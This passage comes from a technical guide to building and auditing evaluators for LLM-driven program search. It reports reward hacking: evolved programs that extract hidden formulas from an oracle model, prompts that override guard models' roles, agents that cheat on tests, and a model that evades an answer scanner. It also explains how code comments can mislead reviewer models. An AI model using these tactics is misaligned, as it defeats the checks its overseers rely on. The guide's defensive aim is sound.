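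The check on code outside the block is the most useful of the five because it enforces something the author already assumes. The others take little effort and catch some careless exploits, but an evaluator that passes all five can still accept every token in the cache. A second language model that reviews the code may notice more, though it also makes mistakes.

### When the model is a coding agent

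All these designs rely on the language model returning only text. The controller decides where that text goes, so the model can affect the evaluator only through the candidate program. A coding agent can also open files, run commands and test its work between submissions. Cheng and colleagues count assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor as examples of the same approach. They hope future systems will work across an entire codebase, but that would remove much of the protection they recommend elsewhere in the paper.

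For an agent, leaving the scoring file out of the prompt hides nothing if the file is on the same disk. The evaluator therefore needs its own machine, or at least an account that the agent cannot use:

1. Give the agent the problem, the starting program and some public tests.
2. Accept only source code for the parts that may change, and insert it into a fresh copy of the fixed code. Files that the agent has stored elsewhere, such as saved answers, then have no effect.
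3. Run the candidate in a new process under the same limits as before, and compute the score where neither the candidate nor the agent can reach it.
4. Return the score and as much feedback as the agent needs, and limit and log the submissions.

The limit on submissions matters because scores reveal hidden answers. For example, if the evaluator counts correct predictions of ten fixed coin tosses, an agent can submit ten heads and then change one prediction at a time. The score rises if the new prediction is right and falls if it is wrong. After ten submissions, the agent knows all ten tosses without seeing any scoring code. Changing the tosses between generations makes this knowledge useless.

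Hiding too much from the agent can also make the results worse. In the caching experiments by Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, the agent that could read the simulator's source wrote much better heuristics than the loop that could not. The agent can have its own copy of the simulator to read, run and break, while a second copy on the evaluator's machine computes the score.

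## Language models as scorers and reviewers

Running a candidate in its own process keeps it away from the evaluator's code. This helps much less when a language model supplies part of the score, because the candidate can change the score through the text the model reads.

An evaluator can use a language model as a scorer or a reviewer. A scorer produces some or all of the score that selection uses, while a reviewer checks candidates that already have a score for exploits. Scoring errors directly affect the ranking, whereas review errors let exploits through or remove legitimate candidates.

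### The function-guessing game

Georgiev and colleagues ran two experiments in which the evolved programs could themselves call language models. In the first, each program had to identify hidden functions, from simple linear ones to very complicated compositions. It earned 1,000 units for each correct guess, and the game ended after five wrong ones. A program could buy three kinds of information:

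- the value of the hidden function at one point, for 1 unit
- the answer to a simple question from an "oracle", a model that knew the function, for 10 units
- an answer from a second model that did not know the function, also for 10 units, including code that the program could run

At first this worked as planned. Programs asked the oracle whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. They then passed the answers and ten function values to the second model, which wrote code to search for the exact formula.

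The evaluator tested each program on about a hundred functions to avoid overfitting. Scoring one program therefore took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model for that role. They had told the model never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve found questions that made it repeat the formula. One reply gave the formula 1/(x + 6) while discussing whether the function was periodic. The best programs were then the ones that made the oracle leak the formula fastest. A program lost 10 units to get a leaked formula and gained 1,000 from it, even when the function was far too complicated to work out from its values.

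The fix was to accept only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and to treat any other reply as "yes". This limits the leak to one bit per answer, whatever the oracle writes. A program could still ask about the coefficients one bit at a time, but ten answers use 100 units and distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. A single function value uses 1 unit and gives far more information.

The remaining problem was that the cheap oracle often answered wrongly, especially about complicated functions, and a program needs several correct answers at once. If each answer is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, ten answers are all right only 11 percent of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise the accuracy per question to 94 percent. But the oracle would probably repeat some of its mistakes each time, so the real gain would be smaller.

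The evolved programs still beat a baseline that could not call models, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped, partly because the second model's search code did not always work. Since the evaluator knows the hidden function, ordinary code could have answered a fixed list of questions without leaks or errors. But this would have prevented the programs from inventing their own questions, which was part of the point of the experiment.

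### A perfect strategy that scored 83 out of 110

The second experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. The evaluator ran the program on all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, with cheap language models acting as the guards, and scored it by the average amount won.

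Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that always wins $110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy is to ask a guard what they would say if asked where the prize is. A liar would lie about the location, and must also lie about what they would say, so the answer is true.

This strategy earned an average of only $83, because the guard models could not reliably follow the convoluted question. If the wrong doors paid $50 on average, the program opened the right door about 55 percent of the time. AlphaEvolve then reworded the question to make it clearer, and the average rose to $94.

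After that, it stopped following the puzzle's rules. The generated text included notes with proposals to attack the simulation, since the guards were only models instructed to play a role. The new prompts asked directly where the prize was and told the guard models, in various ways, to drop their roles and answer truthfully. Successive versions earned $96, $98, $103 and finally $110.

A guard who followed the rules would ignore such an instruction. Suppose a program asks one guard directly about Door A and then, if necessary, about Door B. It wins $110 from the truthful guard, $50 on average from the liar and $70 from the third, or about $77 overall:

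| Strategy | Guards that follow the rules | Cheap models as guards |
|---|---|---|
| Convoluted question, first wording | $110 | $83 |
| Convoluted question, clearest wording | $110 | $94 |
| Direct question with an override | about $77 | $110 |

The evaluator therefore ranked the strategies in the wrong order. It penalised a correct solution for the guards' mistakes, so the search concentrated on correcting those mistakes. Rewording the question was a fairly harmless way to do this and overriding the guards' instructions was an exploit, but the score rewarded both equally. Undeserved low scores matter as well as undeserved high ones, because they mean honest candidates can gain less score than exploits.

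Small differences between these scores, such as the step from $96 to $98, could be chance, because with 36 trials and an average near $95 the standard error is about $6. The rise from $83 to $110 is too large to explain by chance. Even a perfect score on 36 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8 percent.

The guards could have been exact here. A program could submit its questions in a small logical language, and code could work out each guard's answer in all 36 cases. Like the fixed list of questions, this would make the evaluator more reliable but stop programs from writing their questions in English.

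### When there is no exact score to use

For some goals, such as the quality of a piece of writing, nobody can write an exact evaluator. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents MADE, a system for such cases in which a judge model replaces the scoring function and returns written feedback to guide the next changes. The paper acknowledges that the scores are subjective and noisy, but claims that they can still exert stable and effective selection pressure. This is plausible, and the guard models also gave AlphaEvolve enough signal to keep improving. But a judge with a consistent bias gives stable pressure too, so stability is weak evidence that the search is moving towards what the user wants.

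*JET* (2026) tests its judge against known scores before using it. The judge is a program that combines prompts with ordinary calculations to predict the score an existing evaluator would give to a record of an agent's work. A search evolves the judge on labelled records, choosing parents by their training error. The final version is chosen on a private validation set and tested on a separate held-out set. It then stays frozen while it guides a search on new tasks.

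Freezing the judge keeps scores comparable but leaves its errors in place for the whole run. Picking the candidate with the highest score inflates the winner's result, as it does with noisy test scores. Averaging repeated scores will not reduce this inflation if the judge makes the same error each time it reads a candidate. Good accuracy on held-out records does not rule out inflation either, because nobody selected those records for high scores from this judge.

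### Vesper's reviewer

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* introduces Vesper (May 2026), a system in which coding agents write the candidates and a separate agent reviews them. Each agent works in its own copy of a code repository that includes the evaluation code. The process has three steps:

1. The evaluator scores the new candidate.
2. A second agent, in a separate session, reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator.
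3. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents.

The researchers tested Vesper on the 26-circle packing task, with two runs per setting and 40 million tokens per run. The reviewer was always the cheap model gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The table gives averages over the two runs, except for the best score. In the runs without a reviewer, the researchers removed every score above 3 before reporting the best one.

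| Model writing the candidates | Earlier attempts searchable | Flagged | Best score with reviewer | Best score without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 92 of 568 (16.6%) | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 26 of 338 (7.8%) | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0 of 87 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0 of 101 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The paper says that review improved the stronger model's results, but its table shows equal or lower best scores. Review also used part of the token budget, so the runs with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The cutoff at 3 did at least as well and used no tokens. It cannot reject a valid packing, because the areas of 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square add up to at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

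Without the reviewer, the stronger model's runs produced scores above 10¹⁰, so the evaluator must have accepted invalid output. These runs still found excellent packings, perhaps because they found them before most parents were exploits, or because agents that started from an exploit wrote legitimate code anyway.

The paper gives no false-positive or false-negative rates, so it is unclear how many of the flags behind the 16.6 percent rate were right. The cheaper model's flag rate of zero could mean that the reviewer missed every exploit, but the best raw scores in that model's unreviewed runs were all below 2.64, so it probably produced no gross exploits. The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but two models on one task are weak evidence of a general trend.

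### Tests, judges and file checks in EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* has better evidence on error rates, although it tests coding agents on single problems rather than evolutionary search. Each agent gets a hard programming problem, some of the tests and the script that runs them, and it can edit all the files. To detect cheating, the benchmark runs held-out tests (30 percent of the originals, up to ten per problem), has a language model judge the final code, and checks whether the agent changed the test files. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

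The main comparison covers 154 problems and three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The figures for the judge leave out Gemini CLI.

| Method | Flagged | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests | 4 honest solutions | 4 cheats and 3 heuristic solutions that passed everything |
| GPT-5 as judge | 12 of 308 submissions | 3 | 2 of 12 cheats |
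| File checks | 6 submissions, all from Gemini CLI | 5 deletions after the tests had passed | all cheats that left the test files alone |

The four false alarms from the held-out tests were three slow programs and one that missed an edge case. An evolutionary search should usually reject those programs too, so held-out tests are more useful there than they appear in the table. The heuristic solutions are a bigger concern because the test cases were too similar to show that they did not solve the problem in general.

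GPT-5's error rates were 1 percent for false alarms and 16.7 percent for missed cheats. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed nothing. *EvilGenie* therefore calls model judges highly effective, but the sample is tiny. By the paper's own breakdown, Codex and Claude Code cheated on only four of those problems. Catching four out of four is compatible with missing half of all cheats in the long run. (The breakdown also adds up to 11 cheats across all problems, not 12, which would raise the overall miss rate to 18 percent.)

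The true miss rate could be higher, because the researchers only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged. The judge's task was also easy, since each solution was a short program for a clearly stated problem. *EvilGenie* cites a study in which judges did substantially worse on larger codebases. It also cites a METR evaluation in which GPT-5 had the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent.

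### Auditing the whole record in Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) audited everything the models did as well as their final code, because the code does not always show where an answer came from. The benchmark asks a model to improve an agent harness, the code that gives another model its tools and instructions. The improving model can read the expected answers to the validation tasks, so the researchers ran the harness in a separate sandbox without those answers. A scanner searched retrieved web content for known benchmark answers, and any match set that trial's score to zero.

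A scanner that looks for known patterns can miss text that a model has paraphrased or encoded. Huang and colleagues therefore had a Codex-based reviewer read the complete record of every run. It found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner. The researchers scored the affected trials as zero and recalculated that model's result. They report no error rate for the audit, so the reviewer may have missed evasion by the other eight models.

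### How selection turns a reviewer into a target

A reviewer is useful because it can detect problems that no one wrote a rule for. In the KV-cache study, for example, a reviewer that read the code could have detected that the winning policies kept every token.

The objection is that a reviewer's verdict becomes part of the selection rule once it decides which candidates become parents. Suppose two exploits have the same score, and the reviewer flags one and misses the other. Only the missed one can become a parent, and the reviewer will probably miss its children for the same reason. The search then selects for exploits that this particular reviewer can't detect.

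In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process in models trained on learned rewards. They hypothesise that an evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours, that strong optimisation pushes a model towards the behaviours the evaluator misjudges, and that training the model and evaluator together can preserve those errors. In evolutionary search the language model's weights usually stay fixed, but selection among programs can have the same effect.

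If a reviewer misses one exploit in six, as GPT-5 did in *EvilGenie*, and a run produces 26 exploits, the chance that at least one gets through is 99 percent, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors instead depend on the kind of exploit, the reviewer may catch all 26, but any kind it misses will get through repeatedly.

Text in a candidate's code can also mislead a model reviewer. A comment that describes a missing check as complete may reassure the reviewer, and in the logic puzzle a few sentences were enough to override a cheap model's instructions. Removing comments and renaming variables before the review would prevent the easiest version of this exploit, but it would also remove honest explanations. Held-out tests avoid the problem because they don't involve reading the code.

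### Limiting what the reviewer can decide

One way to limit the damage is to let the reviewer reject candidates but never add to their scores. A candidate that fools the reviewer then gets only the score it would have had without one. If the reviewer awarded points, a candidate could rise in the ranking by fooling it. The reviewer may still reject a legitimate program that looks unusual. The legitimate solution that GPT-5 wrongly flagged on the problems with sound tests had an adjustable parameter, as many good search heuristics do. Setting flagged candidates aside rather than deleting them lets the author restore any that the reviewer misjudged.

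Where an exact check exists, its result should override the reviewer's judgement. An exact test for overlaps determines whether a packing is valid, regardless of how suspicious the code looks or how favourable the review is. For constructions such as packings, a reviewer's flag is therefore most useful as a reason to inspect the evaluator. The reviewer's judgement matters more for programs that the evaluator can only measure on test cases, because no exact check covers every input.

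The author also needs to read some of the flagged and accepted candidates to estimate how often the reviewer raises false alarms and how often it misses exploits. If a person reads 50 random accepted candidates and finds no exploits, the true exploit rate could still be almost 6 percent, or about 30 candidates in a run that accepted 500. It also makes sense to read the ten highest-scoring accepted candidates, because an exploit does the most harm near the top of the ranking.

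These measures work well together, but with both rejection and human sampling, the search can still favour candidates that fool the reviewer. A second reviewer that checks only the finished winners avoids this, as a held-out test does. So does a model that criticises the evaluator before the run starts. The second reviewer should be a different model with different instructions, since a copy of the first would tend to miss the same exploits. Its verdicts are no longer independent once the author uses them to revise the evaluator for another run.

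## Testing the evaluator, watching the run and repairing exploits

Flaws in an evaluator are cheapest to fix before the run starts. A sensible order of work is:

1. Score known answers, and inputs that the evaluator should reject.
2. Ask a colleague or a language model to look for exploits in the setup.
3. Run the search on a small budget.
4. Inspect the leading candidates.
5. Repair whatever they exploited and go back to step 1.
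6. Spend the full budget once the leaders of a short run are honest.

### Eleven mathematicians and a critique agent

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes people working roughly this way. For three months, the 11 mathematicians in the study ran AlphaEvolve on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, starting an average of about 210 experiments each. An assistant turned a problem description into a starting program and an evaluator. The user could then run both in a sandbox and see the scores and a picture of the construction. A critique agent checked the setup against the AlphaEvolve team's list of common exploits.

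The participants found the critique helpful, but exploits still appeared often once the search was running. One said that when they thought a run was doing well, "it was cheating". This is to be expected with a list of known patterns, which would not include an exploit such as a redefined list length until someone had encountered it. One participant logged many short experiments on a single problem, then runs of several days once the setup had settled.

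The study is qualitative, drawing on interviews, messages and usage logs. It gives no exploit rate with or without the critique agent, so we can't tell how many exploits the agent prevented. The researchers, who all work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited. Participants could ask the developers for help. They also had no strict limits on computing, so they had less reason to test the evaluator before a run than someone who pays for each one.

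A participant found that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". The tests in step 1 therefore have to run again after every edit to the evaluator, especially if a model made the edit.

### An evaluator for the Heilbronn problem

The Heilbronn problem for six points in a unit square makes a good small example, because mathematicians have proved that the smallest triangle can have an area of at most 1/8. The candidate returns whole-number coordinates from 0 to 10⁹, so a coordinate of 250,000,000 means 1/4. For three points a, b and c, twice the area of the triangle is the absolute value of the determinant

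(b₁ − a₁)(c₂ − a₂) − (c₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂),

which is a whole number in grid units. The following Python function receives the text that the candidate's process wrote. It returns the smallest of these values over all 20 triangles, along with a message.

```python
import json
from itertools import combinations

N = 6
M = 10**9
LIMIT = M * M // 4    # twice the proven maximum area, 1/8

def evaluate(text):
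    if len(text) > 300:
        return None, "output too long"
    try:
        points = json.loads(text)
    except ValueError:
        return None, "not valid JSON"
    if type(points) is not list or len(points) != N:
        return None, "need a list of 6 points"
    for p in points:
        if type(p) is not list or len(p) != 2:
            return None, "each point needs two coordinates"
        for c in p:
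            if type(c) is not int or not 0 <= c <= M:
                return None, "need integers from 0 to 10**9"
    smallest = min(
        abs((bx - ax) * (cy - ay) - (cx - ax) * (by - ay))
        for (ax, ay), (bx, by), (cx, cy) in combinations(points, 3)
    )
    if smallest > LIMIT:
        raise RuntimeError("score above the proven maximum")
    return smallest, "valid"
```

The test `type(c) is not int` rejects decimals and NaN, as well as true and false, which Python would otherwise treat as 1 and 0. The length limit doesn't reject valid answers in ordinary JSON, because the longest has 156 characters. If the score exceeds its limit, the fault is in the evaluator, so the function raises an error to stop the run instead of returning a bad score.

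Restricting the points to a grid changes the area of any triangle by at most about 10⁻⁹, because rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a grid step. The grid is also small enough to avoid overflow in other languages. Each product is at most 10¹⁸, which fits in a 64-bit integer, whereas products on a grid of side 10¹⁰ could overflow.

### Known answers and invalid inputs

The evaluator should pass these tests before any search begins:

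| Input | Correct result |
|---|---|
| (0, ½), (1, ½), (¼, 0), (¾, 0), (¼, 1), (¾, 1), all times 10⁹ | 250,000,000,000,000,000, an area of exactly 1/8 |
| The same points reflected or in another order | the same score |
| Six points, two of them identical | 0 |
| Six points, three of them on a line | 0 |
| (0, 0), (999999999, 10⁹), (999999998, 999999999), (10⁹, 0), (0, 10⁹), (3 × 10⁸, 10⁸) | 1 |
| Five points, or seven | rejected |
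| A coordinate of 0.5, true, NaN or −1 | rejected |
| The optimal points with every coordinate doubled | rejected |

The fifth test checks that the arithmetic is still exact. The first three points form an extremely thin triangle whose determinant is 1, but in double precision the two products round to the same number and the result is 0. The test will fail if someone later converts the coordinates to floating-point numbers.

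A developer can test the tests by deleting one check from the evaluator at a time and rerunning them all. If they all still pass, no test covers the deleted check. Without the count check, for example, a candidate could return five points and score up to √3/9 ≈ 0.19. The limit of 1/8 would expose this, but the limits are looser for more points. For seven or more points, the proven maximum that Georgiev and colleagues cite is 1/9. A candidate that returns seven points when the task asks for 11 cannot exceed that limit, so only the count check catches the exploit.

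In its audit, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found no exploits among the winning programs for two tasks whose evaluators check their output in this way. The tasks were circle packing and a version of the Heilbronn problem in a triangle. The audit covered 120 winning programs for each task, so the true exploit rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent per task.

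Programs that learn from data have no exact answer to test against, but a good program written by hand can be used instead. Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, evolved programs that rank hotels for online searches, and scored the rankings by NDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant hotels are at the top. Before paying for any LLM calls, they built a program by hand from ideas that had worked in a 2013 competition.

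Building it exposed three ways for the correct answers to leak into the program's inputs. One input was each hotel's booking rate. Calculating it from all the training data lowered the validation score by 0.10, because the model memorised the answers. Leaving out only the row to be predicted lowered the score by 0.13, because the rate then revealed the answer. If a hotel has 3 bookings in 10 showings, leaving out a booked row gives a rate of 2/9, and leaving out an unbooked row gives 3/9. Calculating each rate only from other searches avoided the leak. With the lower scores, the search would probably have rejected a useful idea because of a bug.

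Patel and Patel also use the hand-written program to decide whether a search is worth running. The program's gain has to be at least 2.5 times the evaluator's noise, and their program met this threshold with a gain of 0.013. In the search that followed, about 70 percent of the gains carried over to 60,000 held-out queries. In an earlier search, which could change only the training objective, the best result beat its starting program by 0.0002 on held-out queries, a difference indistinguishable from chance. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and two kinds of search, and they developed the rule from the earlier search.

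### Cheap checks first

The Heilbronn evaluator checks the length of the text before reading it and the coordinates before computing areas. With only 20 triangles, the order hardly affects the run time, but it matters a great deal when the final measurement takes minutes. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* divides the work into three tiers:

| Tier | What it checks | In the Heilbronn evaluator |
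|---|---|---|
| Validation | whether the code is well formed and safe to run | none; the program that launches candidates does this |
| Verification | whether the output is correct and meets the constraints | length, type, count and range |
| Evaluation | how good the solution is | the smallest determinant |

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a harness in which a program must pass each tier before moving to the next, so one that fails validation never reaches the tests that need the most compute. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says each evaluation should take about 10 minutes or less, and suggests driving the search with a method that needs little compute and confirming the winners with one that needs more.

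The guides give conflicting advice on partly correct programs. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four of five tests, even where the constraints are hard. *Quantify the optimization target* says correctness should be a hard gate and never part of the reward.

The hard gate is safer. Suppose the score is the fraction of tests passed plus the speed-up. A program that passes four tests out of five and has a speed-up of 1.5 scores 2.3, while a correct program with a speed-up of 1.1 scores 2.1. The search can still use partial credit if every invalid program ranks below every valid one. For example, if correct programs always score at least zero, the incorrect program could score −0.2.

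Cheng and colleagues report that ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs for evolution, while OpenEvolve has no such gate. In their 20 comparisons, OpenEvolve produced the best result nine times and ShinkaEvolve eight times. The two systems differ in so many other ways that these results are weak evidence about the gate's effect.

A failed program should also score lower than any correct one. *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a penalty of −10,000 or −100,000, and a different Google Cloud guide gives negated running time in milliseconds as an example of a score. A correct program that takes 20 seconds would then score −20,000, which is worse than a crash at −10,000. Scoring failed programs as minus infinity, or giving them a separate "invalid" label, avoids the problem.

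The guides also leave it unclear whether error messages reach the language model. *Evaluator implementation patterns* says AlphaEvolve does not use them as a search signal, but the architecture guide says they go into later prompts. A Google tutorial also describes feeding them back to the model. It is safest to assume that the model will read them. A message such as "two circles overlap" helps the model without revealing the tolerance, which "overlap exceeds 0.000001" would reveal.

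### A short run

The first run in Google's tutorial stops after 10 candidates, which is enough to show that the parts work together. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends a budget of about 100 programs for easy problems and thousands for hard ones. Even 100 candidates are too few to reveal most rare flaws.

The audit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* shows how easily a single trial can miss a flaw. Each task had 120 runs of 200 iterations. On Prism, the GPU assignment task, the winner of 22 runs was a degenerate program, such as one that answered only 2 percent of the requests it received. On transaction scheduling, an exploit won only three runs:

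| Task | Chance that an exploit wins one run | Chance that it wins at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Prism | 18% | 87% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2.5% | 22% |

Several short runs are better than one because each starts afresh, but even ten would probably have missed the transaction-scheduling exploit. Changing the model may matter too. The audit found this exploit in three of 120 winners when gpt-5-mini wrote the programs and in none of 118 when gemini-2.5-flash did. That difference could be chance, but a trial that finds no exploits with one model is still weak evidence about another.

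The next step is to inspect the leaders. In the user study, programs often exceeded 1,000 lines, so the mathematicians relied mainly on score charts, constructions and pictures. For the Heilbronn problem, a plot with the smallest triangle highlighted makes gross errors obvious. For programs, comparing a leader with its parent at the point where the score rose most makes it easy to find the edit that produced the gain. The leaders inspected should come from different branches of the search, because copies of one exploit can fill the top ranks and hide others.

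### Warning signs during the full run

Some exploits are too rare to appear in a short run, so the full run needs watching as well. These signs justify stopping to look:

| Sign | An exploit that would cause it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A score beyond a proven bound | six points scoring above 1/8 | none, if the bound is correct |
| A sudden jump | a schedule that scores 21,277 when valid ones reach about 4,400 | a better algorithm |
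| A tie with an unconstrained baseline | a cache policy that deletes nothing | test cases too easy for the constraint to matter |
| Gains about the size of the tolerance | circles that all overlap slightly | fine adjustment near the optimum |
| Many candidates with the same top score | copies of one exploit | all of them have reached the optimum |

An evaluator can check for most of these signs automatically. A score beyond a proven bound should stop the run. The other signs aren't proof, so the evaluator can keep the search from using the candidate as a parent until someone has reviewed it. The baseline comparison also requires the score of a program that ignores the constraint, which the author can measure before the run.

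A new record early in a run is also suspicious if others have studied the problem for years. Georgiev and colleagues beat no known record for Heilbronn's problem in the unit square, although they improved one for 11 points in an equilateral triangle. A new record in the square after 20 candidates would be a reason to check the evaluator before accepting the result.

An exploit can also raise the score without causing any of these signs. In the audit, the simulator for Cloudcast, the data-routing task, calculated the cost from prices in the candidate's answer instead of the prices in the problem. A candidate could therefore deliver all the data and understate the cost. One such program raised the best result of a search method from 1.05 to 1.08 times that of independent sampling, which looks like a believable gain. Running the program again gave the same false cost. The researchers found the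 exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the original one.

If the score stays flat, it may not be giving the search any direction. Google Cloud advises pausing if there is no clear trend after about 1,550 candidates, though it doesn't explain the number. It suggests, among other remedies, adjusting the penalties for broken constraints. Weaker penalties let exploits that break constraints score higher, so the evaluator has to pass its tests again before the run continues.

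### Repairing a contaminated population

Fixing the evaluator is only part of the repair, because the database still contains programs with false scores. The full repair has seven steps:

1. Stop the run and save the exploiting program with its output and score.
2. Fix the check. Add the saved output to the tests as a case that the evaluator must reject (a regression test).
3. Run all the tests, including the valid answers, which should keep their old scores.
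4. Re-score every stored program and construction. Record the evaluator's version with each new score.
5. Delete the invalid ones from the database, from the stored best constructions and from the examples in the prompt.
6. Deal with their descendants, or restart.
7. Make another short run before resuming.

Re-scoring is quick if the database stores each candidate's output. The Heilbronn evaluator can re-score 10,000 saved answers by computing 200,000 determinants, which takes well under a second. If the database keeps only programs and scores, every program has to run again, and some may fail. In the audit, seven of the 120 winners on Cloudcast could not be re-run.

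The researchers saved time by going through each search in order and re-running a program only if its score beat the best valid score so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. The shortcut is enough to find the best valid program for a report, but continuing the search requires re-scoring every program that could become a parent. The researchers point out that storing one number per candidate, such as the share of transactions it scheduled, would have made the re-runs unnecessary.

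A descendant of an exploit may be valid because it has lost the exploit. Once it has a correct score, keeping it cannot produce a false record, though it may still carry code that was useful only with the exploit. In search mode, its score also depends on the construction it started from, so the evaluator has to rerun it from a valid construction. If the new check cannot reliably tell valid descendants from invalid ones, deleting the whole branch is safer.

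Restarting makes sense when removing the programs that use the exploit would leave little of value. In three transaction-scheduling runs, the top-ranked programs all used the exploit, and the researchers dropped those runs from the comparison. Regular snapshots reduce the work a restart repeats. If the exploit first appeared at candidate 1,000 and the author noticed it at candidate 3,000, a snapshot from just before it appeared saves a third of the work. A log of every candidate also helps, because the search may have discarded good programs in favour of the exploit. After its second exploit, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* went back to an earlier program, from a different branch, that the search had not kept.

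In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Vesper bars flagged programs from becoming parents, which limits the spread of an exploit while a run continues. But until someone fixes the evaluator, it keeps giving high scores to new copies of the exploit.

A repair can also change earlier conclusions. Before the audit, the best transaction-scheduling result from evolution was 5.06 times the best from independent sampling at equal cost. After the researchers removed the exploits, the ratio was 1.02. Scores from different versions of an evaluator are therefore comparable only if the author has re-scored the older results.

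### Acceptance by independent checks

A result that survives the run still needs a check that doesn't share the evaluator's mistakes. The false bills show that running the same simulator again is not enough. Ideally, someone who has not read the evaluator writes a second program from the original problem statement. The circle-packing verifier that shared no code with the solver is a good model. For six Heilbronn points, a second program could use another formula for twice the area, the absolute value of

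a₁(b₂ − c₂) + b₁(c₂ − a₂) + c₁(a₂ − b₂),

and it should get exactly the same whole number for every triangle.

Publishing the construction, rather than only a score or a picture, lets other people repeat the check. Six pairs of whole numbers fit on one line, and anyone can compute the 20 triangle areas from them. For Heilbronn points, computing the determinants exactly proves that the construction has the stated score. It doesn't prove that no better construction exists, and for more points that question usually remains open.

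For programs that learn from data, an outside test set provides part of this check. Patel and Patel submitted one evolved ranking program and one conventionally tuned baseline to the 2013 competition's hidden test, once each. The evolved program scored 0.5196, which would have placed 20th of 340 teams, and the baseline scored 0.5140, which would have placed 30th. But the prompts included lessons the original winners had published, so the placing does not show what the system would have achieved in 2013.

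The baseline also has to be fair. When Patel and Patel trained on the full dataset with settings tuned on a small sample, the evolved program scored 0.4490 and the baseline 0.4349. Tuning the baseline for the full dataset raised its score to 0.4544, putting it ahead. When both used comparable settings, the evolved program led again with 0.4619. The first comparison had therefore overstated its lead, giving 0.0141 instead of 0.0075.

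A formula meant to hold in infinitely many cases needs a proof, and such a proof can be hard to check, as with the small Kakeya sets that Georgiev and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve. When Deep Think derived an exact formula for the size of a set, the researchers compared its values with the computed sizes for several primes before trusting the proof. AlphaProof then formalised one of the three-dimensional proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

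The three-dimensional construction for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 has

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 the formula gives 53, and counting the points of the construction also gives 53. Such comparisons are a good test of the formula if nobody fitted it to the same primes. They do not show that the set contains a line in every direction, as a Kakeya set must. For p = 5 there are 31 directions to check.

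The four-dimensional result was harder to verify. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, which could formalise only arguments whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library. Comparison with computed sizes could not test the result either, because the proof gave no exact formula, only an estimate with an error that grows like p^(3/2) times an unknown constant. At p = 101, the error is about 1,000 times that constant, so no single computed size could contradict the estimate. The researchers had to check the proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions.

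Even when a formal proof exists, someone has to read the statement it proves. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but not that the formal definition of a Kakeya set matches the one mathematicians use.
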